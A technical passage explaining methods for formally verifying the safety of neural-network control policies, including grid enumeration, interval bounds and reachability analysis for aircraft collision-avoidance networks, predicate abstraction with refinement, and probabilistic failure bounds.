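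Sampling more points in each cell lowers the risk of missing an action the network chooses there, but doesn't eliminate it. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained a network to drive an underpowered car up a hill and divided the car's positions and speeds into 341,523 cells. They ran the network at 100 random points per cell and still missed an action in one of the cells. ReluVal, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, found the missed action and took 73 seconds, compared with 173 for sampling.

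There are three ways to account for the states between grid points. The checker can change the controller so that the network receives only grid points as input, bound the network's output over each whole cell, or prove that the output cannot change much between neighbouring points.

### Collision avoidance: tables and the networks that replace them

Much of the research on these methods uses the example of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and advise a manoeuvre. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers of ACAS X model an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, as an MDP. A program divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the moment of collision, computing a score for every advisory in every grid state. In flight, the system interpolates between the scores of neighbouring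 grid states and picks the advisory with the best score.

The designers kept the number of variables low from the start. The version that advises pilots to climb or descend reduces all horizontal information to one variable, the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. When there are several intruders, the system scores the advisories against each one separately and then combines the scores, rather than using a table built for multiple intruders. A proof about one intruder therefore does not cover an encounter with two.

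The tables are still too large for the hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns, and its table for turns exceeds 2 GB even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Small neural networks that reproduce the scores need about a thousandth of the space.

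*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents two open systems built on the same pattern for research on such networks. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns.

| System | Variables, with the number of grid values | Grid states |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Relative altitude (65), own vertical speed (39), intruder's vertical speed (39), time to loss of horizontal separation (41), previous advisory (9) | 36.5 million |
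| HorizontalCAS | Distance (32), bearing (41), relative heading (41), time to loss of vertical separation (81), previous advisory (5) | 21.8 million |
| HorizontalCAS with ten values for each speed | The same, plus own speed (10) and intruder's speed (10) | 2.18 billion |

HorizontalCAS is small because Julian and Kochenderfer fixed both speeds, at 200 feet per second for the pilot's own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Ten values for each speed would make the table a hundred times as large. With five scores per state and four bytes per score, it would grow from 0.44 GB to 44 GB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for everything in the ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion states for each combination of previous advisory and remaining time, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

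The networks pick the same advisory as the tables 94.9% of the time for VerticalCAS and 97.9% for HorizontalCAS, and a check has to establish whether the disagreements can cause a collision.

### Rounding the state before the network sees it

If the controller rounds each state to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network, the network can receive only finitely many inputs. In state x, the controller computes f(q(x)), where q is the rounding and f is the network. Running f on every grid point therefore gives the controller's action in every state. The spike between 0.5 and 0.6 no longer matters, because the network never receives an input from that interval. This result holds only if the deployed controller rounds in the same way.

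In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) applied this to networks that give turn advisories based on five inputs, two of which are speeds with four possible values each. The grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. One processor core ran a network of seven layers with 100 neurons each on all of them in 0.87 seconds. Checking any rule about a single decision then only requires looking through the stored outputs. ReluVal took 171 seconds to check one rule on the same network without rounding the inputs.

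For a smaller network with five layers of 50 neurons, the times were 0.38 and 0.62 seconds. The larger network took slightly more than twice as long to check by enumeration and 275 times as long with ReluVal. Enumeration also avoids small arithmetic discrepancies, as long as the checker runs the same code as the aircraft.

A rule usually covers only part of the state space, and the checker has to select every grid point that a state in that part rounds to. Suppose a rule applies to bearings from 10° to 20° and the grid has a point every 9°. The only grid point inside that range is 18°, but a bearing of 10° rounds to 9°, so the check must include 9° as well.

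Rounding can make the controller worse. With 9° between grid points, the bearing may be off by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 50,000 feet away, that error shifts the position the network receives sideways by almost 4,000 feet. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which rounding to the nearest table entry still gave effective advisories, but rounding needs to be tested separately for other tasks.

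Christensen and colleagues use rounding to remove all of the network's errors. They trained new networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, ran them at every grid point, and stored each point where the network disagreed with the table, along with the correct advisory. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of the points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. In flight, the controller rounds the state to a grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network. Including the stored exceptions, HorizontalCAS takes up 4.8 megabytes and VerticalCAS takes up 223.

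The combined controller matches the table at every grid point by construction. This result covers only individual decisions, so it doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart. Rounding makes the number of inputs finite, but the aircraft still move continuously between decisions.

### Bounding the output over a whole cell

Without rounding, the checker needs a statement about every point in a cell. Interval arithmetic provides one by passing ranges through the network in place of single numbers. Take a small network with one input x and the output

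y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) + 0.5,

where y is the score for turning left minus the score for turning right. The policy turns left whenever y is positive. In the cell from x = −1 to x = 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second neuron's between 0 and 1. So y must lie between 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5. That range includes negative values, so it does not rule out a right turn.

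In fact, y never falls below 0.5. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest output of one neuron with the highest output of the other, and no single x produces both. Splitting the cell at x = 0 tightens the bound. In the left half, the first neuron gives 0 to 1 and the second gives 0, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. In the right half, the first gives 1 to 2 and the second gives 0 to 1, so y lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Both ranges are positive, which proves that the policy turns left throughout the cell.

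ReluVal gets tighter bounds by tracking formulas as well as ranges. In the right half, the two neurons compute x + 1 and x. Their difference is always 1, so y is exactly 1.5. If the bounds are still inconclusive, the program keeps splitting the cell until it has proved the rule in every piece or found a point that breaks it.

This can take a very long time. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But n neurons have up to 2^n combinations of on and off, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. Over a small cell, most neurons stay on or stay off, and only the others add to the number of combinations.

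No one knows a method that avoids exponential growth in every case. Jia and Rinard note that deciding exactly whether any input in a region produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems, for which decades of work have found none.

We can see the difficulty by encoding a logic puzzle in a ReLU network. Let the inputs a, b and c range from 0 to 1, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, and consider the condition "a or b or not c". When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the term relu(c − a − b) is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The term a − relu(2a − 1) is 0 if a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive for values in between. A network can add up terms like these for hundreds of variables and conditions. Its output is zero for some input exactly when some set of yes-or-no answers satisfies all the conditions.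 Deciding whether such a set exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Rounding the numbers inside a network, which engineers do to save computing power, is different from rounding its input and does not make the exact question easier in general. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) shows that the question becomes PSPACE-hard with low-precision arithmetic and rules about individual bits.

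Typical queries about small networks are much easier than the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. The rule held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The competition allows at most six hours for a set of queries, an average of less than two minutes for each of these. The best tools combined bounds with splitting, as in the example above. On a set of image networks chosen partly for their difficulty, the best tool solved only 38 of 60 queries.

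The tools also make mistakes, so an important result is worth confirming with a second tool. On the ACAS Xu queries, three other tools lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and the overall winner received one such penalty elsewhere in the competition.

### Covering the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

A checker can also keep the grid points and prove that the network's output changes too slowly to cause trouble between them. First scale every variable to run from 0 to 1. Let g(x) be the score of the best permitted action minus the score of the forbidden one, so that the policy obeys the rule wherever g is positive. A **Lipschitz constant** L is a limit on how fast g can change:

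|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L × (distance from x to y).

If g equals m at a grid point, g cannot fall below zero anywhere in the ball of radius m/L around that point.

To count the points needed, divide the state space into cubes of side h and place a grid point at the centre of each. In d dimensions, the corners of a cube are its farthest points, at a distance of h√d / 2 from the centre. The balls cover everything if this distance is at most m/L, so h can be at most 2m / (L√d). With 1/h points along each axis, the total is

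(L√d / 2m)^d,

where the number in brackets is rounded up. The table gives the number of points if every grid point has a margin of at least m.

| Variables (d) | L/m = 20 | L/m = 40 | L/m = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 841 | 20,164 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2.56 million | 1.6 billion |
| 8 | 5.0 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 4.1 × 10^19 |

At a million states per second, the three grids for eight variables would take about 6 days, 3.5 years and 1.3 million years.

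The checker has to prove a value for L. Estimating it from the slopes between sampled points would repeat the original mistake, because the steepest place may lie between the samples. A simple method is to multiply the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. For the small network above, each of the two layers can stretch distances by a factor of √2, which gives L = 2, although the true slope never exceeds 1. With eight variables, doubling L requires 2^8 = 256 times as many points. In a deep network, the layers' overestimates multiply, and an L that is 32 times too high would require about 10^12 times as many points.

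The method also fails where the margin shrinks to zero, which happens when the policy switches to the forbidden action right at the edge of the region where the rule applies. No finite grid can then cover the last strip beside that edge. Using a single L for the whole state space also makes the grid as fine everywhere as the steepest spot requires. Interval bounds adapt to each cell, so they usually need far fewer cells.

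### Following cells through time

To prove that two aircraft stay apart, Julian and Kochenderfer extended the cell bounds to whole encounters. For each cell, they used ReluVal to find every advisory the network gives anywhere in it, and assumed the network could give any of these advisories at any point in the cell. From this they computed the region the aircraft could be in one second later and marked every cell that touches it. Repeating this step produces an over-approximation, a set of cells that contains all real encounters and some impossible ones. If no marked cell includes a near-collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically), the real system is safe as long as the assumptions hold.

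The impossible encounters come partly from marking whole cells. Suppose an altitude cell runs from 100 to 110 feet, and the intruder approaches vertically at up to 1.7 feet per second. After one second, it may be at 98.3 feet, so the program marks the cell from 90 to 100. In the next step, the program assumes the intruder could be anywhere in that cell, including at 90 feet, so it marks the cell below as well. The intruder can therefore approach at 10 feet per second in the model, about six times its real top speed. Cells of 1 foot would reduce this to 2 feet per second but require ten times as many cells.

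For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the intruder flies level and removed its vertical speed from the network's inputs. Dividing the remaining three variables into a grid gave 653,600 cells. Checking them took more than 52 million ReluVal queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. This proved that if the pilot responds at once with the expected acceleration, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The proof still worked when the acceleration could differ from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, with a separation of 101 feet, but failed when it could differ by 6.

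The proof also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, because the network kept reversing its advice. Adding a rule that forbids a second reversal made the proof succeed again.

Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. The proof guarantees 1,046 feet of separation, but it assumes that the intruder flies straight at 185 feet per second and that the pilot's own aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and turns at exactly the advised rate. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. After retraining the networks to give more alerts, Julian and Kochenderfer could allow variations of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be off by 5%.

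These failures are inconclusive, since the over-approximation may have caused them. Smaller cells might show whether it did, but dividing each of the two speeds into ten ranges would raise the count to 7.4 billion cells. If each query took as long as before, computing the bounds would take 22,700 hours of processor time, or about two and a half years on one processor.

### Searching backwards from collisions

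Most cells in such a grid have nothing to do with a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided them by starting from the collisions and working backwards. They checked the early ACAS Xu networks themselves, 45 in all, over the full range of speeds. Their procedure combines rounding with exact geometry:

1. Divide the near-collision states into small pieces according to position, heading, speeds and the last advisory.
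2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if they followed that advisory.
3. Round these earlier states, run the network on them, and discard those in which it would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the states that remain.
5. Stop when no states remain, which means that the piece is safe, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is the limit of the system's range, so the path leads from a permitted start to a collision.

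Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the networks. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly. They checked for near-collisions once per second. The times below are for a server with 128 virtual processors.

| Speeds allowed (feet per second) | Pieces | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
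| Own aircraft 100 to 1,200, intruder 0 to 1,200 | 1,267,200 | Near-collisions | Usually under a minute to find one |
| Own aircraft 1,000 to 1,200, intruder 0 to 1,200 | 3.7 million | Rounded system safe | 32 minutes |
| Own aircraft 200, intruder 185 | 38,400 | Rounded system safe | 61 seconds |

A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the near-collisions still occurred. In one, a slow aircraft was already clear of the path of a fast intruder behind it. The network turned it back, and the two came within 254 feet of each other. Because the assumptions were favourable, a late pilot or a faulty sensor cannot explain the result.

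The safe results are weaker because they apply only to the rounded controller, and they depend heavily on the speed limits. When Bak and Tran lowered the own aircraft's speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near-collision at 964, again with the original networks.

The third row of the table uses the speeds of HorizontalCAS. On 128 processors, 61 seconds is at most 2.2 hours of processor time, compared with the 227 hours that Julian and Kochenderfer needed for smaller networks. Much of the reduction comes from running the network on rounded states, which takes far less computation than bounding its output over cells.

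Random simulation would have found some of these failures but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about one per 21 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a failure, but the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

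More recent work on these systems has concentrated on single decisions. The ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition all check one decision at a time. For closed-loop safety, Christensen and colleagues cite the 2019 proof and a later comparison of tools for this task, which found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

**Hamilton–Jacobi reachability** is another grid method for closed-loop safety, which control engineers also use without neural networks. It assigns each grid state x a number V(x), the smallest distance to the unsafe region that a run from x reaches in the worst case. Distances inside the region count as negative, so failure is possible from x if V(x) is zero or less.

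Let ℓ(x) be the distance from x itself to the unsafe region, and let f(x, π(x), w) be the next state when the policy π picks the action and a disturbance w, such as wind, does its worst. The calculation starts with V₀(x) = ℓ(x) and repeats

V_{k+1}(x) = min( ℓ(x), min over w of V_k( f(x, π(x), w) ) ).

After k rounds, V_k covers all runs of k steps. If time is continuous, the rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. Engineers often replace π(x) with the best available action. The states with V(x) ≤ 0 are then those from which no controller can guarantee safety, and a checker can distinguish them from states where the policy is at fault. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the method to controllers that do not know the state exactly.

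The next state seldom falls on a grid point, so the program has to interpolate between the stored values. Standard solvers give an approximation that improves as the grid gets finer. Like any test at grid points, this approximation is not a proof by itself. For a proof, the checker must also bound the interpolation error.

Memory limits the method to about five or six variables. A grid with 100 points per variable and four bytes per value takes up 40 GB for five variables and 4 TB for six. When the speeds are fixed, HorizontalCAS has three continuous variables, two for position and one for heading. Adding the two speeds makes five, and storing separate values for each of the five possible previous advisories raises the memory to 200 GB.

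### Uneven grids and safety-critical regions

All the methods that work with cells can save effort by using small cells only where they are needed. Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to prove that the car on the hill always reaches the top. They split a cell whenever the car could remain in it for another step in the model, since it could then stay there forever. Most of the small cells ended up where the car moves slowly or barely overcomes gravity. For VerticalCAS, they put more cells near the altitude of the pilot's own aircraft.

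An uneven grid saves only about as much as removing one variable. Suppose a checker needs cells of width 1/k only along the surface where the policy changes its action. In a space of d dimensions, this surface has d − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes roughly k^(d−1) cells instead of k^d. With k = 100, that is a million cells instead of 100 million for four variables, and 10^14 instead of 10^16 for eight.

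A checker can also leave out regions where the policy's decisions do not affect safety. With HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer tested how close an intruder can be before the system has to react. The proof still worked when the intruder could start anywhere outside a circle with a radius of 6,800 feet, centred 4,800 feet ahead of the aircraft. The proof failed with a radius of 6,000 feet and a centre 4,000 feet ahead. The larger circle covers less than 2% of the area within the system's range of 50,000 feet, and the cells outside it might be able to be much coarser. Even then, dividing each aircraft's speed into ten ranges would multiply the number of remaining cells by a hundred.

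## Grouping states into abstract states

A grid needs cells for every variable, even those that don't affect safety. A checker can avoid this by grouping states according to a few conditions that matter for the property, such as "the truck carries more than one package". States that satisfy exactly the same conditions form an **abstract state**, which the checker treats as a single state.

These conditions are **predicates**, statements that are either true or false in each state. With p predicates, there are at most 2^p combinations of truth values and so at most 2^p abstract states. There are often far fewer, because many combinations are impossible. For example, the nine predicates "x ≥ 1" to "x ≥ 9" produce ten abstract states rather than the maximum of 512.

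**Predicate abstraction** turns the groups into a small model of the task. The model has a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B if the policy's action in at least one state in A can lead to a state in B.

The model is an over-approximation because every step of a real run has a matching transition in it, either between two groups or from a group to itself. If the model has no path from a start state to an unsafe state, no real run leads there either, and the policy is safe. But the model can also contain paths that no real run follows, because a path may enter a group at one state and leave it from another. A failure in the model may therefore be spurious.

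### A spurious failure on the robot's floor

The robot from the first section shows how one extra predicate can remove a spurious failure. Its policy steers up, except in the top row, where it goes straight. Suppose for now that the floor is dry, so the robot always moves as it chooses. It starts at (1,3), and the pit is at (4,3).

The single predicate "the robot is in the pit" gives two abstract states: the pit and the other 24 cells. At (3,2), the policy steers up into the pit, so the model has a transition from the large group to the pit. The start belongs to the large group, so the model contains a failure. This failure is spurious because a robot that starts at (1,3) never reaches (3,2).

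Adding the predicate "the row is 3 or higher" splits the large group into an upper part with 14 cells and a lower part with 10. From the upper part, the policy either moves the robot up a row or keeps it in the top row. Neither move can end in row 3, where the pit is, so the model has no transition from the upper part to the pit. This proves that the robot is safe if it starts in any of the 14 upper cells, including (1,3).

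On such a small floor, it would be quicker to follow the robot through the five cells it visits. But the same three abstract states would be enough for a floor with a million columns.

### One solver query per transition

In a large task, the checker can't go through every member of A to see whether one leads to B. It can instead use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a list of constraints. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) did this for neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* and named the method policy predicate abstraction. Their tasks have integer variables with fixed ranges, and each action changes the variables by a linear formula.

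In their small example, x and y range from 0 to 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. An action subtracts 1 from x and is allowed only if x ≥ y. To find out whether it can turn the predicate from true to false, the solver looks for integers that satisfy

x ≥ y, x' = x − 1, x' < y.

One solution is x = y = 1, so the rules of the task allow the transition. Every solution has x = y, so only the five states from (1,1) to (5,5) can cause it. If the policy picks a different action in all five, the transition does not belong in the model. The query therefore also needs a constraint for each neuron and a constraint that the network scores this action higher than any other.

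These exact queries are slow, because each neuron can be on or off. Vinzent and colleagues try cheaper tests first:

1. Leave the network out. If the rules of the task forbid the transition, the policy doesn't matter.
2. Allow fractions. Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, can then answer the query. If no fractions satisfy the constraints, no integers do.
3. If Marabou returns a fraction such as x = 2.4, split the query into x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 and ask again. Continue until it returns integers or rules out every branch.

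Without the second and third tests, the program hardly ever finished. Stopping after the second test would be slightly faster but would leave extra transitions in the model. In the example, x = 1.5 and y = 1 satisfy the constraints but are not a state of the task.

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task, using networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In *Blocksworld*, the policy restacks blocks and must not put too many on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides numbered tiles and must keep a certain tile out of a certain position. In *Transport*, a truck must not cross a bridge with too many packages, and in *Racetrack*, a car must not hit a wall. Each run could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

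Explicit enumeration checked *Racetrack* in less than a second but ran out of memory on everything else. With suitable predicates, the abstraction proved the *Blocksworld* policies safe from every start state. In the 8-puzzle, it proved safety from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states. In *Racetrack*, it proved nothing until there were enough predicates to distinguish every state.

Part of this advantage comes from how the tasks are written. In *Blocksworld* and the 8-puzzle, moves can fail, and each failure raises a counter for the cost of moving that block or tile. The counters multiply the number of states but don't affect safety, and some of the policies don't read them. For those policies, an engineer could delete the counters from the model. The 8-puzzle would then have at most 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and enumerating them would take only 19 minutes, even at the COOL-MC benchmark's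 320 states per second. The abstraction is more valuable when the policy reads the counters, because then they can't be deleted by hand.

The solver could also search for a whole failing run in a single query, but that query needs a copy of the network for every step. With 64 neurons per layer, Vinzent and colleagues could cover only four steps in *Blocksworld* within 12 hours, and none in the 8-puzzle.

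### Letting failures choose the predicates

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues supplied the predicates by hand. A program can find them itself through **counterexample-guided abstraction refinement**, which uses each spurious failure to decide what to add. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, adapted this loop to neural policies:

1. Build the abstract model, starting with no predicates, and look for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
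2. Take the actions along this path and ask a solver whether the rules of the task permit a real run with the same actions, ignoring the policy.
3. If they don't, find the condition that fails, add predicates that track it, and return to step 1.
4. If they do, run the policy on the states of that run. If it picks the listed action every time, the failure is real and the check ends.
5. If it picks a different action somewhere, add predicates that separate this state from the one that misled the model, and return to step 1.

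To track a condition in step 3, the program works out what must hold before each earlier action. If x ≥ 3 must hold after an action that subtracts 1 from x, then x ≥ 4 must hold before that action.

Step 5 deals with a kind of spurious failure that ordinary systems don't have, in which the rules permit the run but the policy would have chosen another action. Suppose a flaw in the policy makes the robot go straight from (3,3). On a dry floor, with "in the pit" as the only predicate, the model contains a path of three straight moves into the pit. Each of these moves occurs somewhere, because the policy goes straight in the top row and at (3,3). The rules also permit the run along the middle row from (1,3), but the policy steers up at (1,3), so the run never happens.

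The program compares (1,3) with a state that justified the first straight move, such as (1,5). The two states differ only in their row, so it adds the predicate "the row is below 5". This removes the path, because the policy goes straight at only one cell below the top row. The loop has to remove other spurious failures in later rounds.

The new predicate separates two particular states, but it may be far from the boundary where the policy changes its action. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for the variables that influence the policy's decision and tried splitting closer to the boundary. This was sometimes faster, but no variant was best overall.

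The table shows the results of the 2023 loop for networks with two hidden layers.

| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 seconds | Safe, 13 seconds | Safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 minutes | Safe, 5 minutes | Safe, 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8.1 hours | No answer | No answer |
| 8-puzzle | Failure, 5 minutes | Safe, 11.1 hours | Safe, 11.7 hours |
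| 4 blocks, policy reads costs | Safe, 6 minutes | Safe, 10 minutes | Safe, 7.0 hours |
| 6 blocks, policy reads costs | Safe, 40 minutes | Safe, 22 minutes | No answer |
| 8 blocks, policy reads costs | Failure, 3 minutes | No answer | No answer |
| 8-puzzle, policy reads costs | Failure, 2.2 hours | No answer | No answer |
| *Transport* | Failure, 1 second | Failure, 64 seconds | Failure, 1 second |

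The loop proved 14 of the 27 policies safe, found real failures in six, and reached the 12-hour limit on the other seven. Vinzent and colleagues also ran nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, on the same problems. It found some of the failures faster but could not prove any of the policies safe.

In these results, a run stops if the policy picks an action that the task doesn't allow, so a policy can count as safe just by getting stuck early. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) left out the 8-puzzle because their policies never reach its goal. Many real controllers take the best allowed action instead of stopping. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) extended the method to such controllers, but verifying them requires longer queries.

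### Where refinement stops helping

Adding predicates can shorten or lengthen the time. Each abstract state covers a narrower range of inputs, which makes the queries about the network easier, but the number of abstract states can grow exponentially. The 2023 loop usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates, though the two safe 8-puzzle policies needed 123 and 128, and each took more than 11 hours.

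The time also rises with the size of the network. Increasing the number of neurons per layer from 16 to 64 multiplied the time by about 10 for four blocks, 23 for six blocks, and 68 for four blocks with costs. The networks encode different policies, so size may not be the only cause. The largest of them has 128 hidden neurons, compared with 768 for the blood bank's policy, whose size did not prevent enumeration.

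On a finite task, the refinement loop always finishes, because each round separates at least two states that were in the same group. In the worst case, it continues until every group contains a single state. The checker has then enumerated every state, using solver queries where it could have run the network. This is roughly what happened in *Racetrack*, where almost all of the state matters because a crash depends on the car's exact position and speed. Abstraction helps when large parts of the state don't matter for the property.

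Jain and colleagues made the queries easier by replacing the neural networks with tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree picks its output through a series of threshold tests, such as whether x is below 4. They trained the ensembles to imitate neural policies and verified them with Veritas, a solver built for trees. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify.

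They also applied the method to continuous variables for the first time, with a robot that uses laser sensors to avoid obstacles. Its sensor readings do not change linearly as it moves, so the model had to allow a range of possible readings after each action. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) raises the broader objection that in most cases it is unrealistic to expect a discrete model of a physical task to represent the environment faithfully.

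### Bounds on the probability of failure

On the slippery floor, the robot's three-state model again contains a failure, because a slip at (3,3) leads from the upper part into the pit. This time the failure is real, but its probability from the start is only 0.1%. A model without probabilities represents it the same way as a failure that happens on every run.

To get a bound, the checker can keep the probabilities and let the model choose the worst member of the group at each step. This choice turns the abstraction into an MDP, even though the policy has already fixed every action. Write P(s, B) for the probability that the next state after s is in group B. The highest possible probability of failing within k + 1 steps, starting from group A, is then

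u_{k+1}(A) = max over s in A of Σ P(s, B) × u_k(B), summed over all groups B,

with u = 1 for the unsafe group at every step and u₀ = 0 for the others. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives a lower bound.

In the upper part of the floor, the worst cell is (3,3), where the robot falls with probability 0.1. The real robot is there at most once, but the abstract model doesn't record the column, so it allows the robot to be in (3,3) at every step. Its bound for k steps is 1 − 0.9^k. This table shows how the bound improves as the checker adds predicates. It omits column 5 because the run ends there.

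| Predicates in addition to "in the pit" | Bound for 4 steps | Bound for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Row ≥ 3 | 34.4% | 87.8% |
| Row ≥ 3, row ≥ 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Row ≥ 3, row ≥ 4, column ≥ 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Row ≥ 3, row ≥ 4, column ≥ 3, column ≥ 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the first model, the bound widens with every additional step, although a real run lasts only four. In the second model, a robot that has reached row 4 is safe, so the bound stops widening. The last model gives the exact probability, but by then the refinement has put each of the states where the risk lies, (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3), in its own group.

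An **interval MDP** stores less information. For each pair of groups, it keeps only the lowest and highest probability of moving from one to the other, and the solver may pick any values in these ranges that add up to 1. This helps when a policy chooses actions at random and its probabilities vary within a group, because the checker can use bounds on the network's output directly. But the solver can combine extremes that never occur together. In the third model above, (1,3) and (2,3) form one group. A slip from (1,3) keeps the robot in the group, and a slip from (2,3) takes it to (3,3). An interval MDP allows both outcomes in the same step, each with probability 0.1, which raises the bound from 1% to about 1.1%.

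Bacci and Parker built both kinds of model for neural controllers in continuous tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum. Their 2020 method uses an MDP for controllers whose actions sometimes fail, and their 2022 method uses an interval MDP for policies that choose actions at random. Both give bounds for a fixed number of steps. In 2021, Katz, Julian, Strong and Kochenderfer computed probability bounds for collision avoidance networks, using cells that adapt to the network's decisions.

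*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) added probabilities to the refinement loop and removed the limit on the number of steps. Their program narrows lower and upper bounds on the probability of failure from the worst start state until they are at most 0.05 apart. For example, the program took 2.1 hours to show that a four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer fails with a probability between 17% and 19%.

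The program finished on 16 of 32 problems, but in ten of these the policy fails with a probability of at least 95%, and the upper bound is the trivial 100%. The program found a useful upper bound to the required precision in only six problems, all with four or six blocks. For all the *Transport* policies and most of the 8-puzzle policies, it showed at most that the probability of failure is between 10% and 100%.

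A failure is harder to confirm when chance is involved. One path is enough to show that a failure is possible, but showing that its probability exceeds 20% may take many paths whose probabilities add up to more than 20%. These paths must all be possible from the same start state. In eight of the problems, the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths.

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five standard probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Storm solved one problem in 180 seconds, while the new program took less than 80, and the other four checkers solved none. These results don't rule out enumeration, because the researchers had to write the network into the model as a long series of small steps. A tool like COOL-MC, which runs the network outside the model checker, would avoid that overhead.

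### Training a policy on abstract states

Many of these spurious failures arise because the policy picks different actions within one abstract state. Trainify, introduced by Jin and colleagues in 2022, prevents this by training the network to take the abstract state as input instead of the exact state, so it picks one action for the whole group. The checker can find that action by running the network once, and only has to over-approximate the action's effect on the environment.

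*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trainify continues when a check fails. It divides the abstract states more finely where the policy violated the safety requirement and trains a new network from scratch. The drawbacks are that every refinement requires another round of training and that a policy that can't distinguish states within a group may perform worse. As with rounding, the result applies only if the deployed controller groups its inputs in the same way.

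VESPA keeps the existing policy and improves it using the failures the checker finds. The policy must be a single decision tree. Each path through the tree's threshold questions ends in a leaf, and the states that lead to a leaf form a box in which the policy always picks the same action. The checker starts with a box containing every permitted start state and splits it wherever it crosses from one leaf's box into another's. For each piece, it then calculates a new box containing every state that piece could lead to, and it repeats this process for up to 200 steps. If a box reaches the unsafe region, VESPA traces it back to earlier states and starts half of the next training episodes there.

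König and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a cart, which has four variables: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and rotation speed of the pole. Before retraining, the checker could prove the policies safe for 64 steps on average, and after retraining, for at least 93. When the same loop ran without the traced-back failures, the average was at least 85 steps. In the mountain car task, which has only two variables, 53 of 60 retraining runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps.

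### How over-approximation grows from step to step

König and colleagues measured how much larger the calculated boxes are than they need to be. For 18,581 boxes from the pole-balancing checks, they compared the calculated result with the smallest box that contains every state the original box can lead to. The median excess was at most 0.02% of the width in any dimension. A box that grew by this amount at each step would be only 4% too wide after 200 steps.

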